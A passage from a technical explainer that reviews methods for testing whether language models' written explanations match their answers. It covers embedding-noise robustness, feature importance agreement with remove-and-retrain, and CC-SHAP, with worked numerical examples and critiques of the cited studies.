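The opposite can happen too. On the question about the computer and the granddaughter, T5 keeps its wrong answer, "stress", at every variance up to 15. At variances of 10 and 15, its explanation is that "a computer is used to talk to people", which gives a helper no reason to prefer "stress" to the correct answer, "happiness". The test would still count both outputs as stable, because the explanation didn't support the answer without noise either, so the score needn't fall.

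In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) studied how well scores of this kind work. They used the model's own answer as its explanation, because no other explanation could be more consistent with the answer. They reasoned that a good score should be higher for this explanation than for any other, change if a different choice replaced the explanation, and not depend on whether the model's answer was correct.

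They ran these checks on the same three datasets as Wiegreffe and colleagues, using four scores. One score used the same kind of helpers as the explanation quality score, starting from T5's pretrained weights and trained on the correct answers. Another, which Chan and colleagues propose as a replacement, used helpers that started from random weights and were trained to predict the model's own answers.

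| Check | Helpers | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when the explanation is the model's answer | Pretrained | −1.70 | 17.93 | 21.16 |
| | From random weights | 54.77 | 23.83 | 23.48 |
| Change when another choice replaces it | Pretrained | 40.53 | 83.09 | 84.14 |
| | From random weights | 40.83 | 26.21 | 25.55 |
| Gap between correct and incorrect answers | Pretrained | 20.18 | 27.56 | 22.61 |
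| | From random weights | 1.85 | 5.37 | 6.28 |

The pretrained helpers responded strongly when the explanation's meaning changed, and much more strongly than the alternative on the two versions of CoS-E. The explanation quality score is therefore sensitive to the meaning of explanations. But the gap in the last rows is a serious problem for the noise test. The explanation was always the model's answer, so its consistency with the answer never varied, yet the score differed by 20 to 28 points depending on whether the answer was correct. Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which already gives a helper a lot of information about hamburgers and so makes it hard to isolate what the explanation contributed. Pretrained helpers that learned to predict the model's own answers also had gaps of 23 to 33 points, which supports this view because changing what the helpers predict did not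 remove the gap.

Adding noise takes T5 from mostly correct answers to none. A score with a gap like this would change as accuracy fell, even if the explanations stayed as consistent with the answers as before. The size of the gap doesn't carry over directly to Wiegreffe and colleagues' results, because Chan and colleagues grade the helpers in their formula against the model's own answer rather than the correct one. But grading against the correct answer makes the score depend more directly on accuracy, since an explanation that names a wrong answer can then only lower the score.

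The E-SNLI figure of −1.70 is also very unstable. Its standard deviation over three training runs was 8.25, larger than the 7.77-point gap between human explanations and no explanation on that dataset. I would not read much into small changes in an E-SNLI curve.

Even an ideal score of this type would have a narrow scope. Chan and colleagues point out that the bare answer is the most consistent explanation possible, yet it contains almost no information about how a model reasons. They suggest using their replacement in the noise test, which would make the test depend less on accuracy. The test would then compare when the model stops giving its original answer with when its explanation stops indicating that answer, but the reasons given in the explanation would still not affect the result.

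### Garbled text and a missing marker

At the highest noise levels, T5's accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 falls to zero, although guessing among three choices would give 33%. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to outputs that lack the marker "explanation:". They count these outputs as wrong because they can't tell where the answer ends without the marker.

This rule can turn a formatting error into a wrong answer. On a question about what to do when communicating with a boss, T5 correctly answers "transfer of information" at every variance up to 15. At 20 and 25, its output still begins with "transfer of information:", but the marker is missing and the phrase repeats. The test can't show whether the model can still identify the correct answer at those variances. Without the marker, it's also unclear where the explanation begins, so one formatting failure can damage both the answer and the explanation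 at once and produce a match. Researchers could avoid this by supplying the marker themselves or by comparing the model's probabilities for the answer choices.

In most of the printed examples, T5 has stopped writing English by a noise variance of 25. It would presumably fail at translation or summarising too, but that wouldn't show that these tasks share a mechanism with choosing "have fun". Researchers could test for a general breakdown by training the same model to copy out the question as well, then adding the same noise. If copying also failed between variances of 15 and 20, the match between answers and explanations would mainly show that T5 can't read its input beyond that point.

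The test can still detect explanations that ignore the input. A model that attached the sentence about rivers and valleys to every question, as one CoS-E annotator apparently did, would fail because it would keep writing that sentence even as noise made its answers much less accurate. T5's results are good evidence that its explanations depend on the input, but much weaker evidence that they depend on it in the same way as its answers do.

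### Noise in a model that explains first

The noise test has had at least one replication, on a system with a very different design. Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, built RExC, which looks up background knowledge before it explains and answers. It works in five steps:

1. It selects the most relevant parts of the input. For a pair of sentences about cycling, these include "men", "people" and "bicycle race".
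2. It passes them to a separate model that generates everyday facts, such as that a bicycle race requires bikes and that men are people.
3. It selects the facts that are useful for the question.
4. It writes an explanation based on the selected facts and the input.
5. It predicts the answer from the input and from the final internal state of the component that wrote the explanation.

All parts except the source of facts learn together, from correct answers and human explanations.

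Majumder and colleagues tested RExC on five tasks. Three use text: e-SNLI, CoS-E, and a task in which the model picks the sentence that defies common sense. In the other two, which use images, the model either judges whether a picture supports a statement or answers questions about what is happening in a scene. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the internal representations of the input and, in a separate experiment, to those of the selected facts. As before, they compared answer accuracy with the explanations' quality score.

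When noise was added to RExC's input on e-SNLI, accuracy dropped most sharply and explanation quality was lowest at a variance of 25. Majumder and colleagues report similar trends for the other tasks and for noise in the facts, and conclude that RExC's answers and explanations are strongly associated. RExC also passed their version of the feature importance test. The variance of 25 can't be compared with T5's 20, because a variance is large or small only relative to a model's embeddings, and RExC's text components come from BART.

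It isn't obvious what a pass adds here, because the association is part of the design. The predictor is a single layer, so the score it gives to each possible answer *k* has the form

*u*ₖ · *h* + *v*ₖ · *x*

where *h* is the internal state behind the explanation, *x* represents the input, and *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ are learned weights. Noise in the input corrupts *x* directly and *h* indirectly, so both routes to the answer suffer, as does the explanation. It would be surprising if RExC had failed.

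Adding noise to the facts is a better experiment because it corrupts *h* but leaves *x* clean. If the predictor had learned to ignore *h* and answer from the input alone, RExC's answers would have held up while its explanations degraded, which would have exposed the bypass. This didn't happen, which I think is the most informative result the noise test has produced. It indicates that the answers depend on the state that produces the explanation. The direction of the dependence is also clear, whereas in T5 the explanation can be generated from the answer.

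It is harder to say how much the answers normally depend on that state. If noise changes *h* by *δ*, the score for answer *k* changes by *u*ₖ · *δ*, so a large *δ* can flip the answer even when the weights are small. Other results in the same paper conflict on this point. When Majumder and colleagues trained a version without background knowledge, its accuracy on e-SNLI was 92.2%, compared with 92.9% for the full system, which suggests that the facts hardly matter on that task. The same change lowered accuracy by almost ten points on the questions about scenes. But when they dropped only the selected facts and retrained, they report a loss of 0.49 on e-SNLI, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It is hard to see why removing some of the facts would hurt the model so much more than removing all of them.

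The predictor also uses the state *h* without ever reading the words of the explanation. The state could contain the answer, or grounds for it, that never appear in the text, much as the first stage of a pipeline can pass its decision to the second in a code. A user who reads that men are people and a bicycle race requires bikes would know that those facts came from the same state as the answer, but not whether they decided it.

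*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a later paper on explanations for tasks that combine images and text, describes robustness equivalence as one of two proposed measurements of necessary conditions for faithfulness. A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 that use the test found none. Researchers could run it on any current model with public weights, since the test only requires changing the embeddings. Such models would be a harder case than T5 because many can explain their answers without having learned to imitate a dataset of human explanations.

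## Removing important words: feature importance agreement

Noise in the embeddings damages every token of a question at once, so the noise test can't show which words an answer and its explanation depend on. Feature importance agreement concerns individual words. To test for it, Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked each question's tokens by their influence on T5's answer and, separately, by their influence on its explanation. They then masked the top tokens in one ranking and measured the damage to the other output. If "friends" matters a lot to the explanation about having fun, masking "friends" should also make it harder for T5 to answer "have fun".

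### Two rankings from one set of gradients

Before T5 writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. Let *l*ₖ be the logit of the *k*th token that T5 wrote, and let *x*ᵢ be the embedding of the *i*th input token, a list of *n* numbers. The gradient of *l*ₖ with respect to *x*ᵢ also has *n* numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Wiegreffe and colleagues condense the gradient into one attribution by adding up its absolute values, a sum known as the L1 norm:

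*a*ᵢ(*k*) = |∂*l*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ₁| + |∂*l*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ₂| + … + |∂*l*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢₙ|

They also tried adding the numbers with their signs, which worked less well, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel. Suppose the gradient for "friends" is (0.5, −0.4, 0.2, −0.3) and the gradient for "a" is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0). The signed sums are 0 and 0.3, which would rank "a" above "friends". The L1 norms are 1.4 and 0.3, which would rank "friends" first.

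The answer and the explanation usually have several tokens each, so each input token gets two totals:

*A*ᵢ = the sum of *a*ᵢ(*k*) over the tokens of the answer

*E*ᵢ = the sum of *a*ᵢ(*k*) over the tokens of the explanation

Sorting the input tokens by *A* gives the answer ranking, and sorting them by *E* gives the explanation ranking. Explanations are longer than answers, so *E* tends to be larger, but this doesn't affect the test, which uses only the order within each ranking.

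The explanation ranking is harder to interpret than the answer ranking. Several of the twelve words in "Having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do", such as "is" and "that", are there for grammar. An input token's total therefore rises whether it helps T5 write a grammatical sentence or supplies the reason. The gradient also treats the words already written as fixed. If "friends" led T5 to begin with "having fun", and that beginning shaped the rest of the sentence, *E* misses that indirect influence.

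### Why the model needs retraining

Attributions can be wrong, partly because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and removing a word is a large change. A simple check is to mask the top-ranked words and see whether the output gets worse. But masked questions are unlike the questions the model was trained on, so the model may fail because the text is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

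Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. When they trained a new classifier on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

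Their solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), is to alter the training data and the test data in the same way and train a new model. For T5, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Train a joint model on ordinary questions and compute both rankings for every question.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in one ranking, in the training questions and the test questions alike. The mask tokens are the ones T5 already knows from its original training.
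3. Train a new joint model on the masked questions.
4. Measure its answer accuracy and the quality of its explanations on the masked test questions.
5. Repeat with 20% and 30%, with the other ranking, and with tokens chosen at random.

Wiegreffe and colleagues report an average input length of about 14 tokens for CoS-E v1.0 and 20 for E-SNLI, so 10% of an average input is one or two tokens and 30% is four to six.

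### The reliability check and the cross-test

Each retrained model yields two measurements, which serve different purposes depending on the ranking that determined the masks.

| Tokens masked | Effect on answer accuracy | Effect on explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the answer ranking | Reliability check | Cross-test |
| Top of the explanation ranking | Cross-test | Reliability check |
| Random | Baseline | Baseline |

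In the reliability check, removing the tokens ranked as important for an output should damage that output more than removing random tokens does. If it doesn't, the ranking is unreliable and the cross-test can't use it. Such a failure was plausible because in Hooker and colleagues' experiments on images, masking the pixels ranked highest by raw gradients did less damage than masking random pixels.

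T5 passed the check for both outputs. In the same stage, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared raw gradients with a common variant that multiplies each gradient by the embedding. Masking by either method reduced answer accuracy by about the same amount, yet the two methods shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. If these figures are the share of one method's tokens that the other also picked, two random picks would share 10%, 20% and 30%, so the methods' top 30% overlapped about as much as chance would produce. Evidently many different sets of words can hurt accuracy, so passing the check doesn't establish that a ranking found the words T5 relied on.

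The explanation quality score is harder to interpret because, as in the noise test, it moves back towards zero once the explanations are bad enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore use two criteria. If neither a ranking's curve nor the random curve has reached its turning point, the ranking's curve should be lower. If both have passed their turning points, the random curve should be lower, on the assumption that worse explanations now score closer to zero.

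So if masking 30% of the tokens gives a score of −7 for the answer ranking and −9 for random tokens, the result can count for or against agreement, depending on where the curves turned. Neither criterion covers masking levels where only one curve has turned. The turning point is also hard to locate with only three levels.

### Results for T5 and RExC

On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens ranked most important for the explanation lowered T5's answer accuracy more than masking random tokens did, though less than masking those ranked most important for the answer. By the two criteria above, masking the tokens ranked most important for the answer also reduced explanation quality more than random masking did. Wiegreffe and colleagues report the same pattern for CoS-E v1.11 and E-SNLI, and conclude that T5 shows feature importance agreement on all three datasets.

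The paper's rule for passing is easier to satisfy than its definition, which requires agreement in both directions. Under the rule, a model shows agreement in a given direction if at least one of the two results is "notably different from random". The paper doesn't specify how large a difference is notable. The lenient rule didn't affect the verdict on T5, which passed in both directions, but it would matter for a model that passed in only one.

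Majumder and colleagues tested RExC, their model that looks up background knowledge before it explains and answers, and required both effects to be significantly larger than those of random removal. They removed the top 10%, 20% and 30% of input features, which were words in text and patches in images. On e-SNLI and the questions about scenes in pictures, removing the features most important for one output damaged the other more than random removal did. They report similar trends for their other three tasks.

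RExC's design makes this result likely, as it did for the noise test, because words that determine which facts it finds will tend to matter for both the answer and the explanation. Majumder and colleagues also masked the words RExC had selected and retrained the model. Accuracy on e-SNLI fell by 0.45 (out of a maximum of 1), compared with 0.11 when they masked random words. On CoS-E, the losses were 0.24 and 0.10. The selected words clearly matter for answering, but these figures don't measure their effect on the written explanation.

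### One direction lets the explanation follow the answer

An explanation can match an answer just because the model has read that answer before explaining it. The attributions largely avoid this shortcut, but the cross-test allows it again because the retrained model writes a new answer and then explains that one.

Consider again a system with two separate parts, one that picks an answer and one that writes a sentence in support of whatever answer it receives. The following figures are invented. The system is 65% accurate without masks, 60% accurate when random tokens are masked, and 50% accurate when the tokens most important for the answer are masked. Its explanations always support its answers, and a helper that reads them adopts those answers. If the helper alone is 69% accurate, the explanation quality scores are:

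| | Helper with explanation | Helper alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 65 | 69 | −4 |
| Random tokens masked | 60 | 69 | −9 |
| Top of the answer ranking masked | 50 | 69 | −19 |

Masking by the answer ranking appears to damage the explanations much more than random masking. But the explanations support the answers as well as before. This system would pass under the "at least one" rule, even though the part that writes the explanations has no information about how the first part chose the answers.

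The reverse direction is more informative. If tokens that matter for the explanation also matter for answer accuracy, the explanation can't have caused the effect on accuracy, because the model writes the answer first. T5 passed the test in this direction on all three datasets.

Researchers could improve the weaker direction of the test, which masks the words that were important to the original answer, by giving the retrained model that answer and measuring whether its explanation still supports it. Masking would then make the explanation worse only if the model needed the masked words to write it.

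### What a loss after retraining measures

Retraining solves the problem of unnatural inputs, but the researcher then measures a different model from the one that produced the rankings, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the retrained model a surrogate and warns that conclusions about it might not hold for the original. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates how well an attribution method finds a dataset's key features more than it measures a particular model.

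Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. The argument is plausible. Suppose the original model picked "have fun" using only the word "friends", and the mask covers "hamburger". The new model can still learn to answer from "friends", so it should do about as well as the original. If it does worse, the mask probably hid something the original model used. But this assumes that training works equally well on masked text, which isn't certain with a training set as small as CoS-E v1.0's.

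But the size of the loss depends heavily on whether other words in the dataset carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely entirely on "great". If a researcher masks that word and retrains, the new model can learn the same thing from "liked", and accuracy hardly changes. Masking a word that the original model used only a little may cause a larger loss if no other word can replace it. Feature importance agreement compares the sizes of these losses, so redundant words can hide real agreement. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the answer and the explanation use different words.

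Madsen and colleagues address this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is gone, a good attribution method should rank "liked" highly, and the next round will remove it. On a dataset of medical records for diabetes, gradients appeared to find important words only with the recursive version. For the cross-test, however, recomputing the attributions takes the test further from the model whose explanations it was supposed to assess, because after the first round they come from the retrained models.

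*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained model can also learn to predict the correct label from where the masks are, a problem that earlier researchers named class information leakage. In the hamburger example, T5's answer depended heavily on the tokens of "have fun" among the choices. If the answer ranking usually leads to masks on the chosen option, a new model could learn that the option with a masked word is probably correct. It would still have to guess the missing word, but "have" might be enough. In Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment with pipelines, a classifier guessed the decision from the positions of the selected words, which suggests that this kind of leakage is possible for text. Leakage would keep accuracy up and make agreement harder to detect, so it is another reason to distrust a fail but does not undermine T5's pass.

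Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to retraining for a more basic reason. If a trained model becomes less confident when a researcher replaces some words, they write, the replacement unambiguously caused the change. A model that had been trained on such inputs would be a different model. They still see a problem with unfamiliar inputs, because a model that never saw a mask token during training has not learned how to respond to one, so its response may depend on accidents such as its random initial weights.

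They propose including masked inputs in the original training. For every example in a batch, they add a copy with random masks that leave only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six text datasets, the resulting models were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate but much more robust to missing words. Someone who trained a joint model this way could compute its rankings, mask the words, and run the cross-test on the same model. This seems better suited than ROAR to questions about a particular model, though it can't assess a model already trained in the usual way.

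Skipping the retraining isn't a good alternative. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that without it, the results for image classifiers were inconsistent across architectures and datasets. In one type of network, gradients seemed to highlight useful features only if the network had been trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, while in another type they seemed to do so with or without that training. The researchers kept the retraining step for this reason.

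### A better score without better information

Even if retraining worked perfectly, one ranking could get a better ROAR score than another without describing the model more accurately. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with a small example in which an input has two features. The first determines the correct label, and the second is noise. One ranking correctly identifies which feature is important to the model, and this is sometimes the noise. Another ranking always puts the first feature on top, so it contains no information about the model. The second ranking still gets the better ROAR score, because masking by it always removes the feature that determines the label.

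They found something similar in real images. When they blurred attribution maps, which can't add any information about the model, the retrained classifiers usually became less accurate, so the maps scored better. This happened in 76 of 81 comparisons for one kind of blurring and in 74 of 81 for another, probably because blurred maps remove connected areas instead of scattered pixels. To illustrate the effect of shape alone, Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. After they removed half of each image and retrained, accuracy was 71% when they had removed scattered pixels and 28% when they had removed a single rectangle.

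How good a ranking looks depends on which "random" baseline it is compared with. A ranking that brought accuracy down to 50% would look very good against scattered pixels and poor against rectangles. Text could have the same problem. Masking both adjacent words in "have fun" is likely to do more damage than masking one word in each of two choices. If T5's rankings tend to mark whole phrases, they may beat scattered random tokens for that reason.

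### Content words and stronger baselines

Random tokens are a weak baseline in text for a simpler reason, which is that many of them are words like "a" and "with". Imagine an input of 10 tokens, 5 of which are content words such as nouns and verbs. Two procedures have nothing to do with each other, except that each picks 2 of the content words at random. For each word that the first procedure picks, the second has a 2 in 5 chance of picking it too, so their average overlap is

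2 × 2/5 = 0.8 tokens

A random pick of 2 tokens from all 10 overlaps with the first procedure's pick by

2 × 2/10 = 0.4 tokens

The two procedures share at least one word 70% of the time, compared with 38% for a random pick. Their only similarity is that both tend to pick content words, as any competent language model would.

The explanation ranking can beat random masking in the cross-test for the same reason. A question about "eating a hamburger with friends" becomes much harder without "hamburger" or "friends" than without "a" or "with", and a model that explains its answer in sensible English will probably depend on the first two. A pass therefore shows that the answer and the explanation both depend on informative parts of the question. This rules out some bad models, such as one that explains every answer with the same unrelated sentence, but a model can pass with only a weak connection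 between its answer and its explanation.

Hooker and colleagues used a stronger control for images. Along with random pixels, they tested a filter that marks the edges in a picture and takes no account of the classifier. Raw gradients did no better than the filter. Several baselines for text could play a similar role:

- **Random content words.** Mask the same number of nouns, verbs and adjectives, chosen at random. If the explanation ranking damages answers no more than this, the agreement reflects only a shared preference for content words. Researchers could also match the number of adjacent tokens to deal with the problem of shape.
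- **Rankings from another model.** Compute the answer ranking from a separately trained model, and check whether masking by it damages the joint model's explanations as much as masking by the joint model's own answer ranking. If it does, the agreement probably comes from what any model would learn from these questions.
- **Rankings from another question.** Apply the ranking for one question to the same relative positions in another. T5 reads the answer choices after the question, so a ranking that always favours the end of the input would do quite well against random tokens. This baseline would expose it.

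Rankings from another model seem the most useful of these, because they keep almost everything about the task and rule out a shared mechanism. They would also be convenient, since Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained one version of T5 that only answers and another that only explains. If removing words by T5's own rankings still did more damage than using the borrowed ones, the difference would have to come from something about that particular model. Even then, the cause might be accidents of training that affect both outputs, such as how well the model learned a rare word.

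Models of this size train quickly enough to make these baselines practical. Most of Wiegreffe and colleagues' CoS-E models trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and most of their E-SNLI models in around 30 hours. Adding one baseline at three masking levels, with five training runs each, would require 15 models, which would take less than 15 hours for CoS-E and about 450 hours for E-SNLI. Five runs would be worthwhile because retraining gives slightly different results each time. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every setting, and Madsen and colleagues count an attribution method as faithful only if its results are significantly below random over five runs.

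### Do gradients find the right words in other models?

Attribution methods that work on one model may not work on another. Madsen and colleagues compared four methods on eight datasets with two kinds of network and found that none was consistently best, and that how well each did depended on the model and the task. In a harder test, Hase and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget and compared it with a random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Only a search method they had developed themselves consistently beat the random search.

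Basu and Chakraborty (2026) provide more recent evidence in *ICE*, which tests seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They computed attributions from gradients and from attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. For each input, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the tokens chosen by attribution.

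Seven models, four English tasks and two attribution methods gave 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the win rate was below 50%, so the attributions did worse than a typical random set. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients. In one film review, the gradients for a Llama model ranked the word "a" highest and missed "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive".

The figure of 18 needs some care, because completely uninformative rankings would fall below 50% about half the time. Gradients fell below it in exactly half of their combinations, 14 of 28. Some of those 14 were only just below 50%, while eight were below 45%. But gradients can't simply be uninformative, because their win rates vary too much. On the same e-SNLI sentence pairs, their win rate was 29.5% for GPT-2 and 97.2% for Llama 3.1.

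The method of removal also matters. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, changing the method moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold above which they count a result as positive evidence. They recommend reporting results from at least two methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the attributions.

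These results don't overturn the reliability check for T5, which has a different architecture from the seven models Basu and Chakraborty tested. They kept the top tokens instead of removing them, which Hooker and colleagues had found distinguishes less well between attribution methods. They also did not retrain the models, because they wanted to assess them as people actually use them, and masking with retraining is a different test.

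Someone who wants to test another model for feature importance agreement can't assume that its gradients are reliable because T5's were. They would first have to check reliability for that model and task, and possibly for each prompt. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the e-SNLI task with three prompts, and the win rates for gradients were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 was hardly better than guessing on this task, so there may have been little for attribution to detect. Even so, a cross-test would have started with a misleading answer ranking under two prompts and a fairly good one under the third.

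## Comparing input contributions in large language models: CC-SHAP

Retraining T5-Base is feasible, but retraining a model with 40 billion parameters for every ranking and every masking level would take far too much compute. The cross-test also produces one result for a whole dataset, which doesn't help someone reading a single explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore proposed CC-SHAP, which scores from −1 to 1 how similarly the input tokens contribute to a single answer and to its explanation. It works on the unmodified model, without a helper model or human explanations.

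### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each of them adds. Here the players are input tokens, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to the token it writes next. Let val(*S*) be that probability when the model sees only the tokens in the set *S* and masks hide the rest. With *N* input tokens, the Shapley value of token *j* is

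*φ*ⱼ = the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *j*, of [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [val(*S* with *j*) − val(*S*)]

The second bracket is the amount that *j* adds when the model already sees *S*. The first is a weight, which makes *φ*ⱼ the average amount that *j* adds over all the orders in which someone could reveal the tokens one by one. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of 1/*N*, but this cancels in the next step.)

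Suppose a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.33 when it sees neither "hamburger" nor "friends", 0.35 when it sees only "hamburger", 0.60 when it sees only "friends", and 0.70 when it sees both. Then "friends" adds 0.27 if it is added first and 0.35 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.31. "Hamburger" adds 0.02 or 0.10, so its value is 0.06. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the output with all the inputs and the output with none, which here is 0.70 minus 0.33, or 0.37.

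Shapley values also handle redundant words better than masking one word at a time does. If either "great" or "liked" is enough for a model to recognise a positive film review, masking just one of them changes nothing, but Shapley values split the credit equally between them.

The drawback is that the number of sets doubles with each added token, so an input of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 sets. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2*N* + 1 sets at random, or 41 for 20 tokens, so their Shapley values are estimates.

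### From contributions to a score

Shapley values for different output tokens can differ greatly in size, because some tokens are much more probable than others. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore turn the values for each output token *t* into *contribution ratios*:

*r*ⱼ(*t*) = *φ*ⱼ(*t*) / (|*φ*₁(*t*)| + |*φ*₂(*t*)| + … + |*φ*ₙ(*t*)|), where *n* = *N*

The ratios keep their signs, and their absolute values add up to 1. An explanation has many tokens, so each input token gets the average of its ratios over all *T* of them:

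*c*ⱼ = [*r*ⱼ(1) + *r*ⱼ(2) + … + *r*ⱼ(*T*)] / *T*

If *a*ⱼ are the averages for the answer and *e*ⱼ those for the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² × √Σ *e*ⱼ²)

It is 1 if the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to both outputs, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. Here is an invented example with three input tokens and an explanation of only two tokens:

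| | "friends" | "hamburger" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| First explanation token | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second explanation token | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Average for the explanation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

The score is

(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0) / (√0.46 × √0.45) ≈ 0.79

That looks like good agreement, although the answer depends most on "friends" and the explanation depends most on "hamburger". The average also hides the influence of "with", which made the first explanation token more probable and the second less probable, because these effects cancel. The loss is small in this example, but in a long explanation an input token could make some words much more probable and others much less probable, and still have an average contribution near zero.

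The attributions in the T5 experiments were sums of absolute values, so positive and negative values couldn't cancel. But this also hid whether a word pushed T5 towards "have fun" or away from it. CC-SHAP keeps the sign of each contribution, so a word that supports the answer but works against the explanation lowers the score.

### What the ratios leave out

In ComVE, one of the tasks Parcalabescu and Frank used, the model must pick which of two statements is against common sense. In one example, statement A puts lobsters in the ocean and statement B puts them in the mountains. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 chose B. When then prompted with "Why did you choose (B)?", it explained that lobsters are marine animals. Its input for the explanation included its own answer and the second question, which were not there when it chose B.

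Parcalabescu and Frank make the two lists comparable by calculating the ratios only over the tokens of the original question, but this discards how much the question mattered. Suppose the written answer raises the probability of an explanation token by 0.5, while three tokens of the question contribute 0.006, 0.003 and −0.001. The ratios are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the same as the answer's ratios in the example above. An explanation that depends almost entirely on the written answer could therefore score 1.

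The ratios also give every explanation token the same weight, so "that" and "in" count as much as "marine", even if the model could have predicted them from the preceding words while barely using the question. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for explanation tokens to which the input contributes almost nothing, and report that very few cases needed it.

The comparison is also difficult because the answer is a single letter and the explanation is one or more sentences. The labels "(A)" and "(B)" probably matter a lot for choosing a letter and very little for writing the explanation. So even a perfectly faithful explanation would draw on the input somewhat differently from the answer, and nobody knows how high it should score. In their results tables, Parcalabescu and Frank highlight scores of at least 0.10 as high and scores of −0.10 or less as low, but they don't claim that an explanation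 becomes trustworthy at 0.10.

Finally, the sampled sets leave the model with questions full of gaps, which were probably rare in its training data. Hase and colleagues' objection to masks that a model has never been trained to interpret applies here too. But CC-SHAP does examine the model that generated the explanation rather than a retrained substitute.

### Eleven models and five tasks

To compare CC-SHAP with earlier tests, Parcalabescu and Frank built the Comparative Consistency Bank. It covers eleven open models released between 2019 and 2023 and five tasks with 100 examples each. The tasks are e-SNLI, ComVE, and three sets of reasoning problems about causes, ambiguous pronouns and the order of objects. These are the CC-SHAP scores on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer:

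| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | None tested |

Chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, scored higher than the base models they came from in 22 of 25 comparisons across the five tasks. The three exceptions all involve the largest Falcon model. When the models reasoned in words before answering, the chat version scored higher in 17 of 25 comparisons. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size.

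Even the best scores are low, with no model averaging more than 0.26 on any of the five tasks for explanations written after the answer. These scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were bad, because six of the eleven models did no better on e-SNLI than the 33% expected from guessing. If a model answers "neutral" by default, the sentence pair has little effect on its answer, and any sensible explanation will depend on the sentences differently. A low score would then be correct, but it would reflect how the model answers more than how it explains.

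The earlier tests edit the model's input or its written reasoning and check whether the outputs are still consistent. For the smaller Llama 2, their results conflict on which version of the model is more consistent. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI examples that passed.

| Test | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65 | 52 |
| Biasing features | 1 | 38 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 |
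| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 |
| Added mistakes | 58 | 18 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 |

The base version does better on four of these tests, while the chat version does better on the other two and on CC-SHAP. Whether chat training appears to have made the model's explanations more reliable therefore depends on which test a developer chooses.

CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, a test of whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, but the agreement was weak. For each of the 55 combinations of model and task, Parcalabescu and Frank calculated the correlation between an example's CC-SHAP score and whether it passed the test. The correlation averaged about 0.07. It was at least 0.10 in 23 combinations and at most −0.10 in five. With 100 examples, two unrelated measures would reach 0.10 by chance about one time in six, or in about nine of the 55 combinations.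 The connection is therefore probably real, but too weak for one measure to replace the other.

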